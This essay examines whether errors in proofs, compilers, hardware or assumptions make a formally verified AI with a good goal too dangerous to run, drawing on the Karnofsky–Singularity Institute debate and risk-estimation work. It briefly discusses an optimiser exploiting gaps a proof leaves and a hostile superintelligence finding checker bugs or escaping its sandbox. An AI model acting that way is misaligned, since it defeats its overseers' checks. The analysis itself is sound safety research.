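# Whether errors in verified software make it unsafe to implement a specified set of values

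## What it means to specify, implement and verify a goal

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking each step, to show that a program does what a written specification requires. Engineers have applied it to the core of an operating system and to the controllers of mobile robots. It also appears in a thought experiment from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, in which someone writes down a good goal for a very powerful AI and proves that the program pursues it. Some writers hold that running the program would still be too dangerous, because proofs, tools, code and hardware fail in ways nobody foresees. Others think choosing the goal is the harder problem and worry less about the proof. The disagreement depends partly on what a proof about a program covers.

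### From what people want to what a machine does

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry parcels along its corridors, and the staff want the parcels to arrive soon and nobody to get hurt. An engineer turns these aims into a specification, a precise written statement of what the robot is to do. Programmers turn the specification into a program, which runs on a machine with a processor, wheels and brakes. For an AI with a much wider task, the equivalent is a *value specification*, a precise written statement of what the AI is to bring about. A statement counts as a value specification even if it fails to capture what people want.

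Errors can occur at each handover. A *specification error* is a difference between what people want and what the specification requires. An *implementation error* is a difference between what the specification requires and what the running system does. It can come from a mistake in the code, a fault in the compiler (the tool that translates code into instructions for the processor), a wrong assumption about the floor or a worn brake.

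Behaviour alone often does not reveal whether an error is in the specification or the implementation. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish an ideal specification (what the designer wants), a design specification (what the designer writes down) and a revealed specification (what the system is seen to do). In their example, a robot should move a mug without breaking anything, and the designer writes a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises slowness. If the robot then breaks a vase, the penalty for slowness may have been too large, which is a specification error, or the code that computes distances may be wrong, which is an implementation error.

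The goal in the thought experiment usually takes the form of a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the system tries to maximise. The parcel robot's function might give 10 points for each delivery and subtract 1 for each minute. A route with two deliveries in six minutes then scores 14, and a route with three deliveries in twenty minutes scores 10, so the robot takes the first route. An *optimiser* is a system that searches many options for the one its utility function scores highest. Real robots contain modest optimisers. In the "dynamic window" method of steering, the controller discards every combination of speed and turning rate from which the robot could not stop in time, then picks the remaining combination with the highest score for progress towards the goal.

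An optimiser pursues its objective function as written. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps the same dirt and cleans it up again. The program has no bug, but the designer specified the wrong goal and should have asked for a clean floor.

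### Built right, or the right thing built

This calls for two checks, which engineers call *verification* and *validation*. Verification compares the system with its specification ("Did I build the system right?", in the wording of Russell and colleagues), while validation compares the specification with the need behind it ("Did I build the right system?"). NASA's handbook for software engineers describes validation as making sure that the right behaviours have been defined. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies both terms to general-purpose AI, but it counts any justified assurance as verification, with formal proof as one method among several.

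In the general form given by Russell and colleagues, a proof shows only that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world, or if ψ is not what anyone wanted. Further proofs can't fix a bad ψ, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check it against. Russell and colleagues add that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

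### Four faults in one robot

The parcel robot has a real counterpart. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a family of robot controllers avoids collisions, with a computer checking the proofs. For stationary obstacles, their controller may speed up only when the distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than

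v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where v is the robot's speed, b the braking it can count on, A its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions. The term v²/(2b) is the distance the robot needs to stop. The rest covers the worst case, in which the robot accelerates at full power for a whole interval before it can reconsider, and then has to brake away the extra speed.

The proof shows by induction that the robot's distance to every obstacle stays greater than its stopping distance, v²/(2b), throughout the run. A robot at rest and clear of obstacles satisfies this condition. Braking preserves it, because each centimetre the robot covers while braking also shortens the stopping distance by a centimetre. Standing still preserves it trivially, and speeding up preserves it because the longer formula leaves enough room. The condition therefore holds after any number of decisions,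 which means the robot has not hit anything.

Suppose a programmer makes a *coding error* and types v where the formula has v². At 1 metre per second the two are equal, and at lower speeds v is larger than v², so the robot keeps more distance than it needs. Testers who never drive it faster than that will see nothing wrong. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 1 metre to stop, but the faulty term allows only half a metre. A proof about the code would catch this, because it has to hold for every speed and the induction fails above 1 metre per second. Mitsch and colleagues proved their theorem about a mathematical model of the controller, so that theorem alone would not reveal the error. They point to separate work in which other researchers proved that a C program implements the same steering method.

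A *false assumption* is different, because the proof still succeeds. At 1 metre per second, with twenty decisions a second and an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 0.33 metres of clearance if its brakes can slow it at 2 metres per second squared, and 0.61 metres if they can slow it at only 1. Suppose the engineers measured 2 on a dry floor, but the corridor is wet and the brakes deliver only 1. The robot keeps its 0.33 metres and, in the worst case, hits the obstacle at about 0.7 metres per second. The theorem remains true, but its assumption about the brakes was not met. Mitsch and colleagues note that verification can show that the model has no bugs but not that it is realistic. Their partial remedy is a monitor that compares the sensor readings with the verified model while the robot drives, and stops the robot when the two disagree. This helps with many wrong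 assumptions, but it helps less when the wrong assumption concerns the brakes, because the monitor relies on them to stop the robot.

Verifying a program also doesn't rule out a *hardware fault*. Stray radiation could flip one bit in the robot's memory and change the stored braking value from 2 to 6 (in binary, 010 to 110). The program, though still correct, would then compute a safe distance of 14 centimetres when the robot needs 33. A snapped brake cable would have a similar effect without any error in the computation.

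Another kind of error is the *specification error*. One of the properties in the study, "passive safety", requires that the robot never be moving when a collision happens. A robot can satisfy this and still stop suddenly in front of a porter whose trolley has no room to brake. A robot that never moves also satisfies it. Mitsch and colleagues saw both problems and proved stronger properties, namely that the robot leaves others room to stop and that it can reach its destination. Writing a requirement as a formula does push people to consider awkward cases, as the researchers say of their own attempt to define progress, but people still have to think of the stronger requirement themselves, because the proof checker also accepts the weak one.

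So a proof catches one of the four, the coding error, and only if it reaches down to the code.

### How a machine-checked proof works, and what it depends on

People write such proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program that accepts definitions, theorems and proofs in a language much like a programming language. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which describes a project in the proof assistant Lean 4, explains that most of the software helps the user find a proof, while a small piece of code called the kernel checks every step against the axioms and rules of the logic. If a fault in the other software produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, so nobody needs to trust that software. The principle that a small checker should guarantee the whole is called the de Bruijn criterion. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) gives HOL Light as an extreme case, with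 a kernel of only several hundred lines.

The kernel itself may have a *soundness bug*, an error that lets it accept a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a single such bug lets a user prove the statement "False", from which any other statement follows. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3 over its whole release history, but some were introduced when developers later extended the kernel, mainly for speed. The usual remedies are testing, a second, independently written checker, and a proof that the checker is correct. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) notes that such a proof exists for HOL Light. A proof about a checker also needs a checker, so some trust always remains, but the amount can become very small.

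A proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether a definition means what its readers think it means. If the definition of multiplication is wrong, a theorem that uses it may be valid but not be about multiplication.

A proof's *trusted base* is everything it takes for granted: the proof checker, the compiler, the hardware, any unverified code and the assumptions about the environment. (Some writers use "trusted computing base" for the kernel alone.) seL4 is a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. Its developers have proved that its C code meets a formal specification, and *What the Proofs Assume* lists what that proof leaves uncovered. The proof does not cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code or, on one family of processors, about 340 lines of assembly (hand-written processor instructions). It also assumes that the hardware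 works as the model predicts, and that devices able to write to memory directly do not overwrite the kernel. For some processors, the proof no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct, because an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output against the C code.

Two more assumptions concern the proof itself, namely that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked the proof correctly. The developers think both are very unlikely to fail. They tell anyone worried about the proof to worry instead about the assumptions on hardware and unverified code, and they say that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. How often faults have been found in verified software is a separate, empirical question.

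### A question about a hypothetical machine

The thought experiment assumes that the value specification is good, so that an AI that met it would bring about what people want, and that a machine-checked proof shows the program meets it. Implementation errors could then remain only in the trusted base, and the question is whether they are enough to make the program unsafe to run. The distinction between specification errors and other failures was already familiar in machine learning. Rudner and Toner remark that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if it fails for a reason unrelated to the specification.

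Proving that an AI pursues a utility function would take a far stronger proof than the one for the robot. Mitsch and colleagues could leave the optimiser out of their proof because they showed that every option it might receive is safe. A proof that an AI pursues a utility function has to cover how the AI chooses. It also has to cover the AI's model of the world, because the AI scores outcomes that it only predicts. Russell and colleagues suggest that it may be practical to prove that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. Such a proof avoids the need to model the real environment, but leaves open whether the system's knowledge is right.

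Nobody currently builds AI this way. Developers train today's models using a learning algorithm, which gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to improve the score on an *objective function* that measures how well the model does. The objective function is written in the training software. The finished model consists of the parameters and contains no line of code stating what it should maximise, so there is no written goal inside it to prove anything about. Song and colleagues say that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have. Russell and colleagues note that the guarantees available for learning systems are statistical and mostly apply to rather unrealistic settings.

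The question therefore applies only partly to trained systems. People still write the objective function and the code that computes it, and that code depends on ordinary compilers and hardware. A mistake in any of these can change what a model learns, as has happened in practice. But the hypothetical design assumes that the system has the goal its developers wrote down, and even bug-free training software would not show that a trained model had acquired that goal.

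## The argument that a proved design may still be too dangerous to run

In late 2011, readers of the discussion site LessWrong were sending questions to the new executive director of the Singularity Institute. The institute, a charity, wanted to design a Friendly AI, its name for a very powerful AI with reliably good goals. One participant, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, wrote that he was afraid a design would be "shown to be safe" and the proof would then turn out to be wrong or to rest on a wrong definition of safety. He said both happen a lot in cryptography, even after decades of research into how to do such proofs. He expected a proof about an AI to be harder and more error-prone, probably by a large margin, and researchers would not have decades to refine their methods.

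Another participant doubted the comparison, because proofs that an algorithm is correct don't seem to fail as often as proofs that a cipher is unbreakable. Dai agreed and guessed at two reasons. People can test algorithms and discard the wrong ones before trying to prove them correct, and "correct" is easier to define for an algorithm than "secure" is for a cipher. He thought an AI would be worse than a cipher in both respects. A good value specification would remove the difficulty of writing the definition, but not the difficulty of testing.

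### Karnofsky's thought experiment

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made Dai's comment better known in 2012 with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He asks readers to suppose that the institute has built an AI vastly more intelligent than people and has a formal argument that the AI's utility function is Friendly. The institute believes the argument is airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people have checked it. The institute then switches the AI on. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90%, meaning an outcome about as bad as an AI built without such care would bring about. He said he had no "tight argument" for this and quoted the comment to illustrate his thinking.

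His reasons fit into four premises:

1. Complex plans usually fail when the people carrying them out get no feedback along the way.
2. A proof gives no feedback from the world, because checking its steps again does not test its assumptions.
3. When the AI is powerful enough, a small error is enough to cause a catastrophe.
4. Nobody can undo the decision to switch it on.

If all four hold, running the AI is likely to end badly however carefully people have checked the proof.

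Karnofsky states the premise about complex plans explicitly, and the one about proofs follows from his complaint that the institute would be betting on a complex theory without any experiment to test it. He takes the premise about small errors from the institute itself. In his summary of its views, humans value only a tiny subset of what is possible, so a utility function that misses those things produces a world without them, and nobody will be able to stop the AI from bringing it about. The premise that the act can't be undone also came from the institute's side. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited record of a phone call and some emails, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, says that any sudden jump to superhuman AI is dangerous because people could neither correct its course nor reverse it. Two of the four premises therefore came from the side Karnofsky was criticizing,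 which could not easily drop them.

They could more easily dispute the claim about feedback. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong discussion of this part of the post, one commenter asked who had ever proposed not to test. That is a fair objection, since a team could prove what it can and also run experiments on weaker versions. But such tests would miss some failures. Karnofsky mentions an AI whose model of the world is wrong in a way that shows only after the AI has made large changes to its environment. The parcel robot with the mistyped formula would also pass every slow test. A proof would catch that bug, but neither the proof nor the tests would reveal an error in an assumption.

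Another commenter thought that several generations of weaker AIs would come before the first very powerful one, and that they might be much better than people at formal reasoning and could help find and check the proofs. The commenter said this would reduce the risk but not remove it. It would help more against a mistake in the proof than against a wrong assumption about the physical world.

### How much of the argument is about engineering

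Karnofsky thought Dai had understated the danger. When Dai says that the formalisation of safety might be wrong, he could mean either that the formula fails to capture the values the programmers have in mind, or that it captures them exactly but the values themselves are catastrophic in a way nobody anticipated. Karnofsky worried about both. He also worried that a flawed world model could do damage even when the utility function is "well-specified and safe", and said there were probably other failures he hadn't thought of.

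Wrong formulas and catastrophic values are specification errors, so neither can occur if the value specification is good. A flawed world model is an implementation error, because it can make the system fail even when the specification is good. A mistake in the proof does no harm by itself, but it can hide an implementation error that the proof was supposed to rule out. The engineering argument concerns flawed world models, proof mistakes, and faults elsewhere in the trusted base.

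This argument is only part of what Karnofsky believed. He also wrote that designing a Friendly utility function is probably beyond even the best team of humans. His 90% estimate covers that doubt along with all the others, and he gives no separate figure for a design whose goal is right. His scenario also differs from one with a machine-checked program, because the 100 experts have checked an argument that the utility function is good, and Karnofsky doesn't say that anyone has proved that the code implements it. Someone who is sure that the goal is right can therefore accept much of what he says and still reject the 90%.

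### Older doubts about proofs of programs

Computer scientists had argued about the value of such proofs long before. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, claimed that a written proof does little on its own to make a theorem believable. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere. This exposes errors, though sometimes only after years. Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Heawood found the flaw eleven years later.

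Adding more readers doesn't always expose an error in a proof. De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and each group had every reason to find the other's mistake, but neither could. The evidence favored the American result only after another group reached it by a proof of its own. This counts against relying on Karnofsky's 100 experts, who all read the same argument.

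De Millo and colleagues argue that proofs about programs never go through this process, because they are long and shallow, and nobody will read one for pleasure or sketch one on a napkin. They conclude that verifying any system large and flexible enough for a real-world task is basically impossible, and predict that an automatic verifier, if anyone built one, would never report success on a real program.

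The objection that nobody reads the proofs is much weaker than it was. The main reply is that a proof assistant can check them, so people only have to examine its kernel, the definitions and the statement of the theorem. The later proof of seL4's C code is also hard to reconcile with the prediction.

Other points in the paper have held up better, including that the step from people's informal requirements to a formal program is itself informal, so no proof covers it. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a supporter of the paper with ten years' experience of statistical software said he could not recall a case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful. He already distinguished specification errors from bugs.

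De Millo and colleagues also warn of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who are convinced that a system can't fail tend to remove the redundancy that would have limited the damage. Their example is Euclid, a programming language made for verification. Its designers left out special provisions for handling errors in running programs because they expected every program to be verified. A proof can therefore make failures rarer but more damaging. But designers can still include safeguards after a proof, as Mitsch and colleagues did when they added their monitor to a robot controller they had already proved safe.

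The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argues that deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but cannot guarantee how a program will perform, because a program is a causal model of that structure. In his view, a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other researchers called Fetzer's argument a "straw man" in an angry reply, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They said verification researchers did not claim to give an absolute guarantee about how programs run on physical hardware and had carefully described the limits of their proofs. They added that researchers had applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware, not only to abstract programs. Fetzer answered that compilers and processors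 are physical things too, so people can learn their properties only through experience. He denied having called verification useless, but he objected to pursuing it in the belief that it can guarantee performance, a belief he attributed to the computer scientists Hoare and Dijkstra.

Despite the insults, the two sides differed little on substance, since both accepted that a proof cannot guarantee what a physical machine does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, also accepted this. Its *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) presents proofs as a way to gain more confidence than would otherwise be available. But Fetzer's argument shows only that the chance of failure is above zero. That would be true even if the chance were one in a trillion, which hardly anyone would call too dangerous,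 so the argument against running a proved design also needs a rough estimate of how likely failure is.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, supply a way to work it out. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*, and the report can't include the possibility that its own argument is unsound. Write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". The chance that people care about is then

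P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the chance of X given A. Ord and colleagues take a chance of one in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a chance of one in a thousand that the catastrophe occurs. The total comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far likelier explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

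Now apply this to a proved AI design, with figures chosen only for illustration. The proof and its assumptions imply that the system fails disastrously with a chance of one in a million. There is a 5% chance that something in the argument is wrong (a mistake in the proof or a false assumption) and a 50% chance of disaster if so. The total is

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5%, which is 25,000 times the claimed risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the engineers improve the claimed figure from one in a million to one in a billion, the total stays at 2.5%, so any further effort should go into making flaws less likely or less harmful.

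Ord and colleagues argue that when the claimed probability of disaster is extremely low, doubt about the argument raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. Although any argument might be flawed, they point out that a second, independent argument for safety reduces the remaining doubt. If each of two arguments has a 5% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If disaster has a 50% chance in that case, the overall risk drops to about 0.125%. But two proofs that rely on the same processor and the same model of the world would both fail if the processor or the model were wrong, so the second proof would add much less.

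Whether a 2.5% risk is too dangerous to take also depends on the alternative. One commenter on Karnofsky's objection argued that even a dedicated team might fail at building a Friendly AI, but that not trying would almost certainly lead to an unfriendly one. A 2.5% risk looks good compared with that outcome, but terrible compared with leaving the machine switched off, if everyone else would do the same. Karnofsky's alternative was software that only reports what it calculates and leaves people to act, which he thought would reduce the risk more than a theory of Friendliness could.

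### Where the numbers could come from

Nobody has a record of proved superintelligent designs to calculate a failure rate from. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that this is normal in risk management, where people who can't avoid a choice have to use imprecise and contested probabilities that experts derive from qualitative judgement. That justifies using rough estimates without showing which ones to use.

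Support for the 5% comes from evidence Ord and colleagues collected on how often careful people make mistakes. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1 to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues suggest from this evidence that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable. At that rate, an argument with fifty such calculations has about a 4.9% chance of containing at least one mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses a chance of one in ten or one in a hundred that the Large Hadron Collider's safety assessment is in error, and 5% falls between the two.

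However, these rates are for people working by hand, and a machine-checked proof should be much less prone to this kind of slip. According to a passage that MIRI quotes, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the logical system is consistent. So the fifty-step calculation does not apply to machine-checked proofs.

Ord and colleagues divide the doubt about an argument more usefully, into whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. The chance that the argument is sound is the product of the three chances, where the chance for the model assumes that the theory is adequate. Suppose these are 99% for the theory, 96% for the model and 99.99% for the calculations, where the last figure reflects machine checking. The product is about 95%, which leaves the same 5% of doubt as before, but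 nearly all of it now concerns whether the formal description matches the real machine and its surroundings. Someone who defends the 5% for a machine-checked design has to justify doubt about that match, and the evidence on arithmetic is of little help in doing so.

The 50% is harder to support, because a flawed proof can still have a true conclusion. *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* suggests that this is perhaps the most common case in mathematics, and cites Hilbert, who found errors in Euclid's proofs although the theorems were still true. Similarly, a software bug may have no effect or may only stop the program. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* treats the chance of a flawed assessment mainly as an upper bound on the collider's risk, since a mistake in a physics paper doesn't make a collider dangerous.

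There is a reason to expect worse luck with an AI. *AI safety mindset* compares the problem with computer security, where an intelligent adversary looks for any flaw in the defence. A system smarter than its designers may likewise find ways to optimise that they did not foresee. If an optimiser's search tends to lead it to whatever gap the proof has left, then 50% is not extravagant. This is the premise about small errors again. The formula doesn't supply it, and without it the risk can be very small:

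| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Risk this adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% (one in a million) |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 95% | about 90% |

The last row shows what Karnofsky's figure of over 90% requires. Because the chance of disaster after a flaw cannot exceed 100%, the argument must be flawed about nine times in ten or more, even after 100 experts have approved it, and almost every flaw must be fatal. Ord and colleagues report no error rate near this for work done with comparable care. They also mention audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real-world use, but spreadsheets that 100 experts had examined would be a fairer comparison.

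Karnofsky's belief that no human team can design a good utility function could support the 90% figure. If he is right, any argument that the function is good will almost certainly contain a mistake, however many people have checked it. His remark that complex plans usually fail without feedback also suggests a high number, but he gives no count of such plans, and it isn't clear that a design with a machine-checked proof is comparable to an untested business plan. If the goal is assumed to be right, the case for 90% mostly disappears. A risk of a few per cent is easier to defend, and with everyone's lives at stake it would still be a strong reason not to run the program if there were a safer option.

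In September 2012 Karnofsky added a note to his post pointing to replies from the institute's Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which he answered in the comments. He left the 90% figure in the text. In 2016 he wrote that he had come to see the risks from advanced AI as much more important than he once had. That is compatible with his 2012 objection, which was to one proposed solution. If a checked argument for safety is worth as little as he thought then, the problem is harder, so the risk deserves more attention.

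## The reply that choosing the right goal is the harder problem

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, and Muehlhauser, its executive director, answered Karnofsky in 2012. Neither claimed that a proof would make an AI safe. Yudkowsky suspected that Karnofsky was attacking a caricature, in which programmers put all their effort into a proof that turns out to be about as relevant as a proof that the processor does its arithmetic correctly. He wrote that safety is "carried mostly by proving the right thing". He thought 90% was too low an estimate of the danger from a team that forgot this. He also thought that an AI given most goals that look plausible at first glance would kill everyone, even if the team could prove that it would keep those goals.

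Yudkowsky thought nobody could justify Karnofsky's 90% figure for a team that took great care over the goal, because he didn't see how anyone could know in advance that such a team would still miss something fatal. He argued that the human brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, so what people want is complicated but not endlessly so, and there are a limited number of mistakes to make in specifying it. The team could also choose a goal that leaves room for some of its own mistakes. The institute's proposal of this kind, coherent extrapolated volition, was roughly to aim the AI at what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

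This is a fair objection to a confident 90%, but it doesn't supply a lower number. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for guessing wrong, but Karnofsky's scenario allows no wrong guesses. A finite problem can also be too big for the people working on it. One reader gave the example of Google's Chrome browser, which is finite but which attackers had recently broken into by chaining fourteen bugs together. The argument from the brain also concerns only the goal. The size of the human brain doesn't limit the number of bugs in a program, and attackers got into Chrome even though its designers knew they didn't want strangers taking over the browser.

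Muehlhauser used examples from cryptography to reach the same ranking of the two problems. His 2013 essay on proofs for MIRI describes an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979 with a proof that breaking it is as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that attackers could break the scheme much more easily if they could trick a user into decrypting a text they had chosen. Rabin's proof was valid, but his definition of security had left out this kind of attack. In another case, the proof itself was wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature in 2007 with a four-page proof of its security, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break.

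Muehlhauser thought a definition of friendliness would be much harder to get right than a definition of security, because it takes a lot of philosophy, and people are bad at philosophy. That seems plausible, but it compares two definitions, and the institute needed to compare the definition with the proof. Dai also expected proofs about an AI to be much harder than proofs about ciphers. If both tasks get harder, the comparison with cryptography doesn't show which is the larger danger.

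### Why they wanted proofs at all

Even if the choice of goal matters most, the institute had a reason to spend so much effort on proofs. It expected a very powerful AI to rewrite its own code many times. Unlike learning a new fact, a rewrite changes the program itself, and a mistake in the part that controls later rewrites can permanently change the system's purpose. Yudkowsky explained this worry in 2013 to Karnofsky and two machine learning researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic), in a meeting recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

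Small risks add up quickly in such a system. Suppose each rewrite has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing an error, independently of the others. The chance that 10,000 rewrites all go well is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

so only about 37% of such systems get through without an error. After 1,000 rewrites the figure is still 90%, but after 100,000 it is less than one in 20,000. If 99% of systems are to survive 10,000 rewrites, the error rate has to be about one in a million.

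The sum rests on two pessimistic assumptions, that every error is permanent and that the error rate stays constant. A system whose goal is intact might find and repair a harmless bug, and a system that is getting smarter might get more careful. If the chance of error halved with each rewrite, the total over any number of rewrites would stay below 2 in 10,000. A system could also make fewer changes. One defender of the institute's research argued that a mind relying on ordinary human reasoning would either lose its values while making a billion changes to itself or see the danger and decline to make them. He thought only formal proofs could give enough confidence in most of those changes.

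Steinhardt asked in the meeting why statistical testing couldn't give the guarantee. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky accepted such guarantees where they apply. After 1,000 draws from the same barrel without a failure, he would trust that the next draw had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. That failure rate would be far too high for 10,000 rewrites, and showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. But his main objection was that the trials come from a different barrel. A system that behaved well 10,000 times in simulation, when it was modestly intelligent, is in a new situation when it is far more intelligent and acting in the real world.

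Muehlhauser compared the job to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test some parts and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays cause a fault. Steinhardt replied that guarantees are unusually easy to make about space because there isn't much in it. This doubt applies to proofs as much as to tests, because both depend on a description of the surroundings, and Mars is easier to describe well than everything a very powerful AI might meet.

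### Does a longer proof have more ways to fail?

Proofs help with the sum only if their errors don't accumulate from one rewrite to the next. In a 2005 mailing-list comment, Yudkowsky argued that they don't accumulate because, he wrote, "There are no independent sources of failure." MIRI quotes a passage from the same comment on the reliability of long proofs.

This is nearly right for the steps of a machine-checked proof, because the kernel applies the same few rules every time. If the rules and their code are sound, every step the kernel accepts is valid, and any fault in them was there from the start. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the kernel is unsound. A system that relies on it for 10,000 rewrites still has at least a 99.9% chance of avoiding errors from this source, because all the rewrites depend on the same kernel being sound.

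The claim has exceptions. Stray radiation can flip a bit while the kernel is checking any step, so a longer check is riskier. This matters little, since most such faults would crash the check or make the kernel reject a valid step, and a second run on another machine would expose nearly all of the rest. A soundness bug that only an unusual combination of steps triggers is a more awkward exception. Checking more proofs gives more chances of hitting it, and an AI that searches for any proof the kernel will accept may find the bug before people do. Yudkowsky said in the 2013 meeting that nobody needs to care where a proof comes from unless its source is a hostile superintelligence able to break out of its sandbox (the closed-off environment in which it runs).

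The largest exception concerns assumptions. A rewrite that moves the system to a new kind of processor, or gives it a new theory of physics, needs a proof with new assumptions, and each of these can be false independently of the others. Let q be the chance that something all the rewrites share is wrong (the logic, the kernel or the original description of the world) and r the chance that a single rewrite adds a false assumption. The chance that nothing goes wrong in n rewrites is

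(1 − q)(1 − r)^n

If q is 5% and r is zero, the result stays at 95% however often the system rewrites itself. If r is 1 in 10,000, the result falls to about 35% after 10,000 rewrites, which is no better than the result calculated without proofs. The 2005 claim therefore holds for deduction, but it applies to self-modification only if the rewrites need no new assumptions about the world.

Even then, the proofs do not reduce q. If the team proved the wrong theorem at the start, the mistake would survive ten thousand perfect rewrites. This is probably the best reason for Yudkowsky's ranking, because if self-modification becomes that reliable, much of the remaining danger lies in the goal that the system preserves.

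However, nobody knew how to make such proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of successors much like themselves, with similar goals, and found that the most straightforward design is limited by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. By this theorem, a logical system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore can't prove in general that whatever a successor with the same logic proves will be true. It can trust a successor with a weaker logic, but then each generation's logic is weaker than the one before.

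Work on this continued long after the exchange with Karnofsky. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that the obstacle applies to agents that must prove their actions good. They add that, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013, agents that reason with probabilities escape it. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would keep their properties over time. Demski and colleagues sketch first results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, but these agents are idealised, and the results are still a long way from a proof about a program someone could run.

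MIRI also did not expect to prove everything. It suggests in a footnote that early systems might have several layers, with only the top one, which controls the rest, built to allow formal proofs. The lower layers would then belong to the trusted base, where errors are likely, according to the engineering argument.

### Can a plan be too dangerous when nobody has a better one?

Muehlhauser also had another answer to the 90% figure. The institute agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and had spent years explaining why the first twenty solutions people think of all fail. So, he argued, Karnofsky's first objection "punts to" his second, the proposal to build tool AI instead. If tool AI isn't much safer, the first objection amounts only to the claim that a theory of Friendliness can reduce the risk but not remove it, which the institute had always said. The same charge appears in the comments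 in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, where another participant called it an excellent rebuttal for some meanings of "extraordinarily dangerous" but not all.

Karnofsky didn't accept this reply. He thought tool AI was one safer approach, but even if he was wrong about that, there might be others that the institute hadn't thought of, or that would become possible only with later progress in AI. The institute went beyond warning that AI is dangerous, which he took to be a common view. It promoted a particular way of building AI, which he thought was more dangerous than ordinary software development, with its repeated cycles of trial and correction.

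Karnofsky was right that a plan can be dangerous even if nobody has a better one. A doctor with no other treatment to offer can still say that an operation will probably kill the patient. But whether to go ahead with the plan depends on the alternative, which the institute expected to be someone else's unfriendly AI. His argument decides the matter only if there is time to wait for the better approach.

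Muehlhauser stood by his charge and said the two of them were talking past each other. He said that a self-improving AI with a proved goal was only one option the institute was considering, and that the expertise it wanted to gather included comparing that option with other designs. This reply makes the institute's mission easier to defend but does little to defend the design Karnofsky had attacked.

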